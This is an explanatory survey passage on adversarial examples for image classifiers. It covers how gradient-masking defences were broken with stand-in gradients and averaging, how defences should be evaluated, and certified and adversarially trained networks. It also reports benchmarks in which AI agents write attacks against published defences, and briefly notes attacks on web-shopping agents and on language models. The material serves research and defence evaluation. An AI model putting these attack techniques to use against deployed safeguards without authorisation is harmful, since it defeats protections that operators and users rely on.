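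- **Vanishing and exploding gradients.** The defence runs a long chain of computations. If each of 100 steps halves the gradient, only about 10⁻³⁰ of it is left at the end, and if each step doubles it, it grows by a factor of about 10³⁰.

### A stand-in for the missing slope

Rounding shows most clearly how a gradient can disappear. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.1 before classifying a picture, in the hope of wiping out small perturbations. The picture has two pixels, a and b, and the "gibbon" logit minus the "panda" logit is

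10a − 10b − 0.5

The original picture, (0.52, 0.50), rounds to (0.5, 0.5), which gives −0.5, so the answer is "panda". If the attacker raises a to 0.53, it still rounds to 0.5 and the result is the same. The measured slope is zero, so a gradient attack doesn't change the picture. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) notes that the slope of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, and that this also makes networks that store their numbers at low precision look more robust than they are.

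Athalye and colleagues' answer is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the defence normally to see what the classifier does, but replaces the awkward step with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. Rounding changes a pixel only slightly, so the simplest stand-in is to pretend that it changes nothing. The gradient is then (10, −10), which tells the attacker to brighten a and darken b. With steps of 0.02, the attack goes as follows:

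| Step | Picture | After rounding | "Gibbon" minus "panda" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.52, 0.50) | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 |
| 1 | (0.54, 0.48) | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 |
| 2 | (0.56, 0.46) | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.5 |

The first step seems to have no effect, but the second raises pixel a past the point where it rounds up, and the label changes. Neither pixel has changed by more than 0.04.

The attacker has to keep the real rounding when checking the result. Without it, the picture after the first step would score 10 × 0.54 − 10 × 0.48 − 0.5 = 0.1, and the attacker would stop there, thinking the attack had worked. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in for both the score and the gradient was useless against one defence and many times less effective against another. The stand-in's gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack usually needs more steps. The audio attack on DeepSpeech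 handled MP3 compression in the same way.

The stand-in for a defence doesn't have to leave the image unchanged. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The attackers' stand-in for it was a ramp that rises gradually where the real encoding jumps from 0 to 1.

### Averaging, and searching somewhere else

Against defences that use randomness, the attacker computes the gradient several times, with fresh randomness each time, and follows the average. This method, called expectation over transformation, was also used to make the 3D-printed turtle, but there the average was taken over random changes in the camera's view.

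Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off some of the network's units each time it classifies an image. Its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients per step reduced its accuracy to zero. Another defence resizes an image of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size below 331 and places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame. There are about 12,500 combinations of size and position, and its designers had called an attack over many of them "computationally impossible", but the attacker only needs a random sample at each step. The attack made the classifier give every test image the attacker's chosen label, even though Athalye and colleagues counted a success only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

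Attackers need reparameterisation, a change in what they search over, when a defence uses a long chain of computation. Defense-GAN, for example, has a generator G that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. Given an image x, it searches for the z whose picture G(z) is closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x. The search takes many steps, and backpropagation through all of them gives poor gradients.

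The attacker can skip the search by choosing z directly and minimising

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · loss(G(z))

The attack produces a picture that looks like the original image but gets the wrong label. Because the generator can draw this picture exactly, a perfect search for the closest picture it can draw would leave it unchanged. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it neither vanishes nor explodes. The attack worked for every digit and needed changes only about 1.5 times as large as on an undefended classifier.

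Reparameterisation showed that the idea behind Defense-GAN was unsound, but it did not work on the real defence, whose imperfect search often ends at a slightly different picture and so destroys the attack. The team instead used a stand-in gradient, which reduced accuracy to 55%. They also used a stand-in gradient to break PixelDefend, a defence that cleans images with a long chain of small decisions.

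### What was left of the nine defences

The table compares what the designers reported with the accuracy that remained after the attacks. The changes to the images were small in every case, at most 0.031 per pixel value (about 8 of 255 levels) for the defences tested with the ℓ∞ norm. Where a defence could include adversarial training, the figures are for the defence without it.

| Defence | Data | Reported | Remaining |
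|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (detector) | CIFAR-10 | Adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | One-step test only | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Over 95% for the strongest version | 55% |
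| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

The input transformations included cropping, JPEG compression, reducing the number of brightness levels, and rebuilding the image from patches of clean ones. Attackers defeated cropping by averaging gradients over many random crops. They defeated compression and reduced brightness levels by replacing each transformation with a differentiable approximation when computing gradients. Defeating the patch method required both techniques.

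The detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality measures how an image's distances to its neighbours are distributed. Its designers presented it as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence, but they had tried to defeat it themselves and failed. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made examples that the classifier misread with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

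Adding a broken defence to a sound one can weaken it. Thermometer encoding's designers combined it with adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, and reported 80% accuracy. The stand-in attack reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. The designers had trained the network on examples from a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a strong one.

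The two methods that held up in these tests train on adversarial examples, and the results first reported for both were modest. The next section covers them.

### Warning signs, and why they prove little

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make a tester suspicious:

- A one-step attack works better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. Any classifier must fail if the attacker can replace the whole picture.
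- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

Several of the papers whose defences were broken had contained such signs. Examples transferred from another network reduced the combined thermometer defence's accuracy to 67%, while its designers' white-box attack left it at 80%. An attack in the Defense-GAN paper had no limit on the size of the perturbation, yet it fooled the strongest version of the defence less than 5% of the time.

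Other researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that did so. Its counterexample is parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add. The designers of that defence had reported none of the five signs.

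They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, using adversarial training with a budget of 4 brightness levels. Under a ten-step attack, the network was 50.9% accurate without the noise and 60.6% accurate with it. When the attack averaged 25 gradients at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%. The noise had therefore weakened the network, and the apparent gain came entirely from the unreliable gradients. A vision transformer showed the same pattern. Its accuracy was 31.1% with noise and 27.2% without it, but the noisy version fell to 25.9% when the attack averaged over five draws.

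Popovic and colleagues did not repeat the five checks, so the counterexample depends partly on the original paper's report. It is still convincing, because Athalye and colleagues had said that the signs might not cover every case. A warning sign is good evidence that a test has gone wrong, but the absence of all five is only weak evidence that the test worked. Popovic and colleagues recommend always adding an attack with averaged gradients, though they accept that this won't catch every failure either.

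### New rules for testing a defence

The 2018 study also set out how designers should test their own defences. They should state exactly what the attacker knows and may change, and make a claim that others can check, such as "90% accuracy at ε = 0.031 against an attacker with full access". They should then attack the finished defence with full knowledge of how it works. If they change the defence afterwards, they need to test it with a new attack.

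Designers shouldn't count a slow attack as a failed one. A classifier that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second. When designers run several attacks, they should combine the results image by image. Suppose two attacks each fool the classifier on a different half of the images. Reporting only the stronger attack gives a robust accuracy of 50%, although an attacker who tries both can fool the classifier on every image.

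In 2019 nine researchers expanded this advice into joint guidelines, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The group included Carlini and Athalye, who had broken many defences, and Papernot and Mądry, who had designed some. The paper's standard perturbation limits, 8 of 255 levels for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST, remain common in benchmarks.

Guidelines alone did not solve the problem. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, even though the designers had already tried adaptive attacks. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) summarises their lesson as a rule that the attacker must know how the defence works and be free to change strategy in response. Running a published attack with one extra term for the new defence is often not enough. Tramèr and colleagues also argued that an attacker learns more from a defence's code than from its paper, because the paper's description is rarely complete.

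AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in the same year, automates the routine part of testing. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as safe only if all four fail. Two are versions of APGD, a form of projected gradient descent. The third looks for the nearest decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients, so it can expose a defence that only hides them. The fixed settings stop a designer from presenting the failure of a badly tuned attack as evidence of robustness. A poor result proves that the defence is weak, but because AutoAttack isn't tailored to the particular defence, a designer who gets a good result still has to try an adaptive attack.

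### Purifiers since 2020

Many newer defences clean images with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into pictures by removing a little of it at a time. The defence adds noise to the incoming image, which masks the adversarial perturbation, and then removes the noise in many steps. These defences combine the randomness and the long chain of computation that made earlier defences hard to test.

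The simplest stand-in gradient doesn't work well against a diffusion purifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that blurring and JPEG compression leave most of an image unchanged, so an attacker can compute gradients as if they did nothing. A diffusion purifier redraws much of the picture even when nobody has altered it, so this approximation is poor.

*Keep It Real* (2025) reports two attempts to break such a purifier. In the first, the attackers trained a separate network to imitate the purifier and used it as the stand-in. Accuracy stayed at 69%, no lower than without an attack. In the second, they shortened the purifier to nine steps so that they could compute the true gradient through the whole defence. After 100 attack steps, the estimated worst-case accuracy on 64 images was 14.1%. The purifier's randomness may explain part of the fall, since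 it makes the classifier mislabel some images even without an attack. Even on this weakened purifier, the test took two days on two high-end graphics processors.

Defences that purify an image over many steps can keep good robustness figures for years because computing the exact gradients needed to test them takes so much memory. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes a way to compute those gradients without running out of memory, and notes that these defences are particularly vulnerable once the attacker has accurate gradients.

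Athalye and colleagues broke JPEG compression as a defence in 2018. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested it again, along with added noise, as a way to protect AI agents that look at pictures of web-shop pages. When the attacker didn't know about the defence, the agent's accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. When the attacker did know, accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1%. The test covered only 60 pages, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the drop is far larger than the margin of error.

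### AI agents that break defences

Breaking a defence takes an expert, but a computer can easily check the result by counting how many altered images the classifier gets wrong, so the task is a convenient test for AI agents. *AutoAdvExBench* gives an agent a defence's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and the agent must write an attack. The agent succeeds if the classifier's accuracy falls below half its original level.

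Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers for defences and found 211 suitable ones with public code. They got the code to run for only 46 papers, which gave 51 defences because some papers had several versions. They added 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, which contain real defences rewritten as simply as possible.

The benchmark's first version appeared in March 2025. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented an updated one at the ICML conference that July. The table gives the share of defences that each agent broke.

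| Agent | Exercises | Published code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the published defences. Results on tidy code are therefore a poor guide to what an agent can do with the code that researchers release.

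In the March version, the agent worked in four stages, much as a person would. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences to run on an image in the right form, obtained a gradient for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and an iterative attack on 11. In one case it replaced a step that had no gradient with one it had made up, the sum of the pixels, which gave no useful direction. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that the old version doesn't have.

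The 37% therefore partly reflects software trouble, and the remaining 63% of defences are not necessarily robust. Human attackers had already broken some of them. Some of the agents' successes may also not be real breaks, since the team sometimes used simplified versions of a defence and does not treat an agent's success as definitive. Familiarity with published attacks probably didn't inflate the scores much, because giving an agent the paper that described the attack made little difference.

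These figures are probably out of date. The project's public list of runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no model from 2026. In a related field, *Claudini* (2026) reports that white-box attacks designed by AI agents outperformed more than thirty existing methods of attacking language models.

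## Adversarial training and certified defences: what they achieve and what they cost

Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defences in 2018, and only two kept their reported accuracy. Both trained the network on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues developed the better of the two, and most of today's robust image classifiers use a version of it. Other researchers have looked for proofs that no change within a set size limit can alter a network's answer. Both approaches make the network less accurate on unaltered images.

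### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues looked for weights that give a low loss even after an attacker has altered every image as harmfully as the budget allows:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the designer's. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training loop uses projected gradient descent to approximate it. For CIFAR-10 the loop was:

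1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Attack each image with seven steps of two brightness levels each, within a budget of 8.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and their correct labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss, then repeat with the next batch.

Step 3 treats the altered images as fixed, although the best attack changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds here, but the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training, so the shortcut seems to work.

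The seven attack steps make each update take several times as much computation as usual. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that the ten-step version now in common use takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training.

Adversarial training also requires a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks against the iterative attack, the networks gave every image the same label, although the same designs learned the task well when trained on unaltered digits. The decision boundary has to be more complicated because it must keep all the altered images in a box around each example on the correct side, rather than only the example.

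Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of a wide CIFAR-10 network on unaltered test images from 95.2% to 87.3%. Under the strongest white-box attack tested, in which the attacker could see the network's weights, its accuracy was 45.8%. It did much better against attackers who could not see the weights, scoring 64.2% on images altered to fool a separate copy that also had adversarial training, and 86.0% on images altered to fool a copy without it.

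Mądry and colleagues called their CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory", but it has lasted. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests published defences with AutoAttack and records any stronger attacks found, lists their method at 44.04% accuracy under attack. Attacks reduced the accuracy of many other defences from the same years to zero.

### Convex bounds

A failed attack does not prove that a network is safe, since a better attack may exist. A certified defence tries to prove safety for each image separately. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

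The set of outputs an attacker can reach is hard to check directly because its shape is complicated. Convex methods enclose it in a larger, simpler shape and find the worst point there. If that point gets the correct label, so does every output the attacker can reach.

Most of the complication comes from the units that turn negative numbers into zero. Suppose the attacker can move such a unit's input anywhere between −1 and 1. A graph of the unit's output is a bent line that stays at 0 until the input reaches 0, then rises to 1. The convex method replaces this line with the triangle whose corners are (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Linear programming, a standard and reliable technique, can then find the worst point of a network made of such triangles. But the triangle includes outputs that the unit can never produce. At an input of 0, the real output is 0, while the triangle allows anything up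 to 0.5. This slack builds up from layer to layer, and for a large network the bound may be too loose to be useful.

Designers therefore train the network to make the bound small. In 2018 Wong and Kolter trained an MNIST network this way and proved that its error rate stays below 5.8% for any change of up to 0.1 per pixel. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang used a different convex bound and networks with a single hidden layer, and proved an error rate of at most 35% for changes of the same size.

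Ordinary photographs are much harder. RobustBench includes one provably robust CIFAR-10 network, from 2020, with a budget of 8 levels. It classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, and its certified accuracy is 32.24%. That bound is tight, since AutoAttack lowers the network's accuracy to 32.64%.

### Randomised smoothing

In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used a method that adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Their proof of robustness applies to the result of this vote and requires no analysis of the network, so it works for any classifier, however large.

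Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. If at least a share p_A of all possible noisy copies get the winning label, and at most p_B get the runner-up, no change with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left. If nothing is known about the runner-up except that it gets at most 1 − p_A, the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

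Suppose σ is 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier labels 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies of a photograph "panda". The true share could be slightly below 90%, but with 99.9% confidence it is at least 89%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.89) is 1.23, R is 0.5 × 1.23, or about 0.61.

This works because the noisy copies form a cloud around the photograph, and the attacker can only move that cloud. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary straight across the attacker's path and 89% of the cloud on the "panda" side. That boundary is 1.23 standard deviations, or 0.61, from the cloud's centre. Until the centre crosses it, more than half of the copies are still classified as "panda". Cohen and colleagues proved that no other boundary would let the attacker succeed with a smaller move.

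A radius of 0.61 is small for a large image. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a photograph, each value can change by about 0.4 of a brightness level. More noise would increase σ but make the copies harder to classify. The number of samples also limits the radius, since even 10,000 identical votes would give a radius of only 1.6 in this example.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% for changes with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5. The classifier usually has to be trained on noisy images first. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares ℓ1 certificates on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 0.5, it lists certified accuracies for earlier methods of about 10% to 13% without such training, hardly better than guessing among ten classes, and 56% to 70% with it. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes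 another option, which is to put a network that removes noise, typically a diffusion model, in front of an existing classifier.

Smoothing is slow because it requires thousands of classifications per image. The Laplace-bridged method speeds up certification almost tenfold by replacing much of the sampling with a calculation.

### Networks whose output cannot change quickly

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds the guarantee into the network by limiting how much the output can change when the input changes. The network has a Lipschitz bound K if its output changes by at most K times the length of the change to the input. When the sign of a score f(x) decides between two classes, no change to the input shorter than |f(x)| / K can change the answer. For example, a score of 0.8 with K = 1 gives a safe radius of 0.8.

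Multiplying the bounds of the individual layers gives a bound for the whole network, but it is often far too high. Ten layers with a bound of 2 each give K = 1,024, and the radius shrinks to less than 0.001. Hu and colleagues use layers that rotate or shift their input without stretching it, so K stays at 1. Computing the certificate takes a single classification and involves no randomness.

The largest CIFAR-10 network, trained with generated images, had an accuracy of 92.7% on unaltered images. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 55.8% for 108/255. On ImageNet, one network scored 57.0% on unaltered images and 41.2% certified at a radius of 36/255. Another, trained for a radius of 1, scored 41.0% and 22.4%. These are large improvements on earlier networks of this kind, but a change of size 0.14, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each pixel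 value by less than one brightness level.

### Protection against one norm need not cover another

The certified scores for LipNeXt can't be compared directly with the RobustBench scores for an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels, because the two budgets allow different changes. A network can be safe within either budget and fail within the other. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench uses. But an attacker with that ℓ2 budget can change a single value by 127 levels, far above the ℓ∞ limit of 8.

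Mądry and colleagues tested their ℓ∞-trained MNIST network with ℓ2 attacks, and it seemed to hold up well even at a norm of 4.5. Later in 2018, Schott and colleagues found that it was highly susceptible to ℓ2 and ℓ0 changes. The network had learned to treat each pixel as either black or white, which removes small changes but also leaves gradient attacks with little slope to follow. Attacks that didn't use gradients found much smaller ℓ2 changes that fooled it. The original ℓ2 test had therefore overstated the network's robustness because it relied on gradients, as had the tests of many of the broken defences.

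### The best scores so far

Nearly all the highest scores come from adversarial training with larger networks and far more images. RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 network is Bartoldson and colleagues' from 2024. Its leading network for CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of small pictures but sorts them into 100 classes, dates from 2023 and was trained partly on 50 million generated images.

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports higher scores on both collections. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) names a Swin-L, a type of vision transformer, as the leaderboard's top entry for ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives AutoAttack results for a network of that type on a sample of 1,000 images.

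| Images | ℓ∞ budget | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 | RobustBench leader (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 | Wu and colleagues (2025) | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 of 255 | RobustBench leader (2023) | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 of 255 | Wu and colleagues (2025) | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet | 4 of 255 | Swin-L, tested by Reznik and colleagues (2026) | 79.7% | 62.3% |

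*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that training on over a billion web images raised the ImageNet record for ℓ∞ robust accuracy by 11.4 points, from just under 60% to about 71%.

Small differences between the top-scoring networks mean little until someone has designed an attack for the specific network. MeanSparse, an addition to an already trained network, seemed to raise the CIFAR-10 record under AutoAttack to 75.28%. An attack using stand-in gradients then reduced its score to 73.10%, below that of the same network without MeanSparse. Wu and colleagues' figures also come from AutoAttack alone, but they used standard adversarial training, whose scores have rarely fallen in this way.

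Bartoldson and colleagues investigated how far larger scale could raise the CIFAR-10 score. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images and fitted the loss on attacked test images with

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of weights and D the number of images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E remains however large they become, and the fit also allowed B and E to depend on how realistic the generated images were.

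The fitted formula helped the researchers choose better combinations of model size and data. It also predicted that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, and that reaching this level would take around 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024. This prediction is very uncertain because it extends far beyond the measured range, and better training methods would change it. Still, it suggests that scale alone was an impractical route to robustness with the methods of the time.

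The limit of 90% may come partly from the test. Three members of the team and GPT-4 judged 727 of the 2,629 altered images that their best network had misclassified to be invalid, because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Some of the invalid images clearly showed a different object. Assuming people would have recognised every image that the network got right, people's average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49%. Three colleagues are a very small sample, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that a change of 8 levels never alters what a small picture shows.

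### The price in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report accuracy on unaltered images without an ordinary network's score for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for 186 robust models from RobustBench. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the robust models lost on average, first against the best ordinary model and then against an ordinary model with an identical architecture, where Bunzel could find one.

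| Images and budget | Robust models | Loss against the best | Loss against the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8 of 255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8 of 255 | 38 | 29.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4 of 255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 (30 models) |

Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary model overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best model usually has a stronger design as well. Comparing models with the same architecture is fairer, but it may understate the loss, since many robust models were trained with extra or generated images that the ordinary ones lacked. The loss has shrunk over time. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ group trail the best ordinary model by an average of 5.9 points.

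Whether a robust model is the better choice depends on how common attacks are. Raff and colleagues' rule, described earlier, assumed that a robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on others, which is true of none of these models. The RobustBench leader for CIFAR-10 misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered images and 26.3% of attacked ones. Compared with an ordinary network that misclassifies 4% of unaltered images and every attacked one, it makes fewer mistakes overall only if attacks make up more than about 3% of inputs. For a robust model with the average scores in Bunzel's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ group, the threshold is about 14%.

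### Robust networks and human judgement

In some respects, a network that ignores changes people can't see classifies pictures more like people do. Reznik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with images on which a robust and an ordinary network disagreed, and people tended to agree with the robust one.

They then used an image generator to search for pictures that one robust ImageNet network confidently gave one label, such as "lion", and another network confidently gave a different label, such as "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of 1,008 such pictures. The four networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

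The first result is less damning than it sounds, because the four scores have to average about 50%. Each picture has two labels and the two networks always disagree, so exactly one of them matches each answer. The experiment does show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. A better test used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were chosen to be difficult, so the gap on ordinary photographs is probably smaller.

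### Does robustness need more data?

In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues proposed that robust classification takes more training examples than ordinary classification. They proved this for an artificial problem with two classes. In one class, the average pixel values form a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s, and in the other class every sign is reversed. Random noise hides the pattern in any single picture.

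Suppose each picture has 10,000 pixels, and each pixel has noise with a standard deviation of 5. A classifier can use a single training picture as its weights, multiplying each pixel of a new picture by the matching training pixel and adding up the results. For two pictures of the same class, the total averages 10,000 and typically varies by about 2,600, so its sign is almost always right. But most of each weight is noise. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.5 can exploit all of that noise, as in the linear argument, and lower the total by about 20,300, which reverses the answer. If the classifier uses the average of 100 training pictures instead, most of the noise cancels out, and the same attack lowers the total by only about 5,000, which is too little to reverse the answer.

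Schmidt and colleagues showed that no learning method avoids this problem. When the noise is close to the highest level at which one example is enough for ordinary classification, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of pixels.

Experiments with real images support the idea. Wu and colleagues trained the same transformer on different mixtures of CIFAR-10 photographs and generated pictures. With photographs alone, it scored 77.16% on unaltered images and 56.85% under an iterative attack. With 90% generated pictures, it scored 94.40% and 73.77%. Both scores rose, but the gap between them stayed at about 20 points. Other networks may gain less, because transformers need unusually large amounts of data.

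### Does robustness conflict with accuracy?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that some of the loss in accuracy would remain even with unlimited data. In their example, each input has one strong feature that points to the correct class 95% of the time, and many weak features that each do so only slightly more often than not. Together, the weak features identify the class more than 99% of the time, so an accurate classifier uses them. But an attacker can reverse all of them with a small change, so a classifier that resists the attack has to rely on the strong feature, which is too large to reverse, and is right only 95% of the time.

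They proved that if the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of e has a robust accuracy of at most

e · p / (1 − p)

If the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, a classifier with a 1% error rate on unaltered inputs can't exceed 19% accuracy under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. The designer therefore has to choose between higher accuracy on unaltered inputs and higher accuracy under attack.

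The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends on the assumption that no robust feature predicts the label correctly more than 95% of the time. People recognise objects accurately and are rarely fooled by changes this small, so photographs must contain better robust features than that. Both kinds of accuracy rose together in Wu and colleagues' experiment, which also suggests that existing networks have not yet reached any unavoidable trade-off between the two.

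### Useful patterns that people do not see

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, including Tsipras and Mądry, tested whether the fragile features in real photographs carry genuine information. They started with the CIFAR-10 training images and an ordinary network:

1. Pick a random target class for each image, for instance "cat" for a photograph of a dog.
2. Alter the image slightly until the network classifies it as the target.
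3. Label the altered image with the target class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels only.

Nearly every image in the new collection looks to a person like a normal photograph with the wrong label. Yet the new network, trained on these images, correctly classified about 63% of unaltered test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing.

In a stricter version, the target was always the next class in the list, so every dog had the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible dogs would give real dogs that wrong label. The network still classified about 44% of ordinary test photographs correctly, so it must have learned from the small alterations. These alterations contained patterns that help to identify a cat, although people don't notice them.

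This explains why a network trained only for accuracy is fragile, and why a robust one is less accurate, since it can't use some of the information that would help it classify images. It also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because different networks trained on similar photographs learn the same patterns. It doesn't explain every adversarial example. In a reply the same year, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing about the target class.

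### Explanations from geometry

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network confidently puts in one class, including ones that look like noise to a person. They started from random noise, followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident, and measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class varied in only about 10 to 20.

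A set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to almost every point. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, the average squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimensions increase from a few to all 3,072. A photograph of a dog would therefore always be near something that the network calls a cat. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes were more robust, as the explanation predicts, but even the most robust networks had classes with far more dimensions than the set of photographs.

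The evidence is a correlation, so the smaller dimension may be a side effect of robust training. The comparison is also uneven, because it sets everything the network accepts against photographs alone, and people would recognise a cat in many other kinds of picture.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a network can be vulnerable to small adversarial changes before any training. They studied two-class networks with random weights that apply the same small filters all over an image. With a probability of at least 95%, one gradient step on the input changes the network's answer. For a typical input with d values, the step's length is about 1/√d of the input's length, up to a constant factor. For a photograph with 150,528 values, 1/√d is about 0.26%.

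The main argument takes three facts about such networks, each of which holds with high probability:

- The output is at most some constant a in size, and its sign gives the class.
- The gradient at the input has a length of at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient's length therefore stays at or above 2C/3 throughout that region. Following the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers a positive output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. Since the output started at no more than a, it becomes negative and the class changes. A slightly longer argument extends this result to a single straight step.

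The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, limits on how the layers' widths change, and a smooth activation function, which excludes the common function that sets negative numbers to zero. Training changes the weights, so the theorem doesn't apply to a finished classifier. But the theorem does show that a network can be fragile without learning fragile patterns from photographs, so the features that Ilyas and colleagues found can't be the only cause of fragility.

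## Defences for voice assistants

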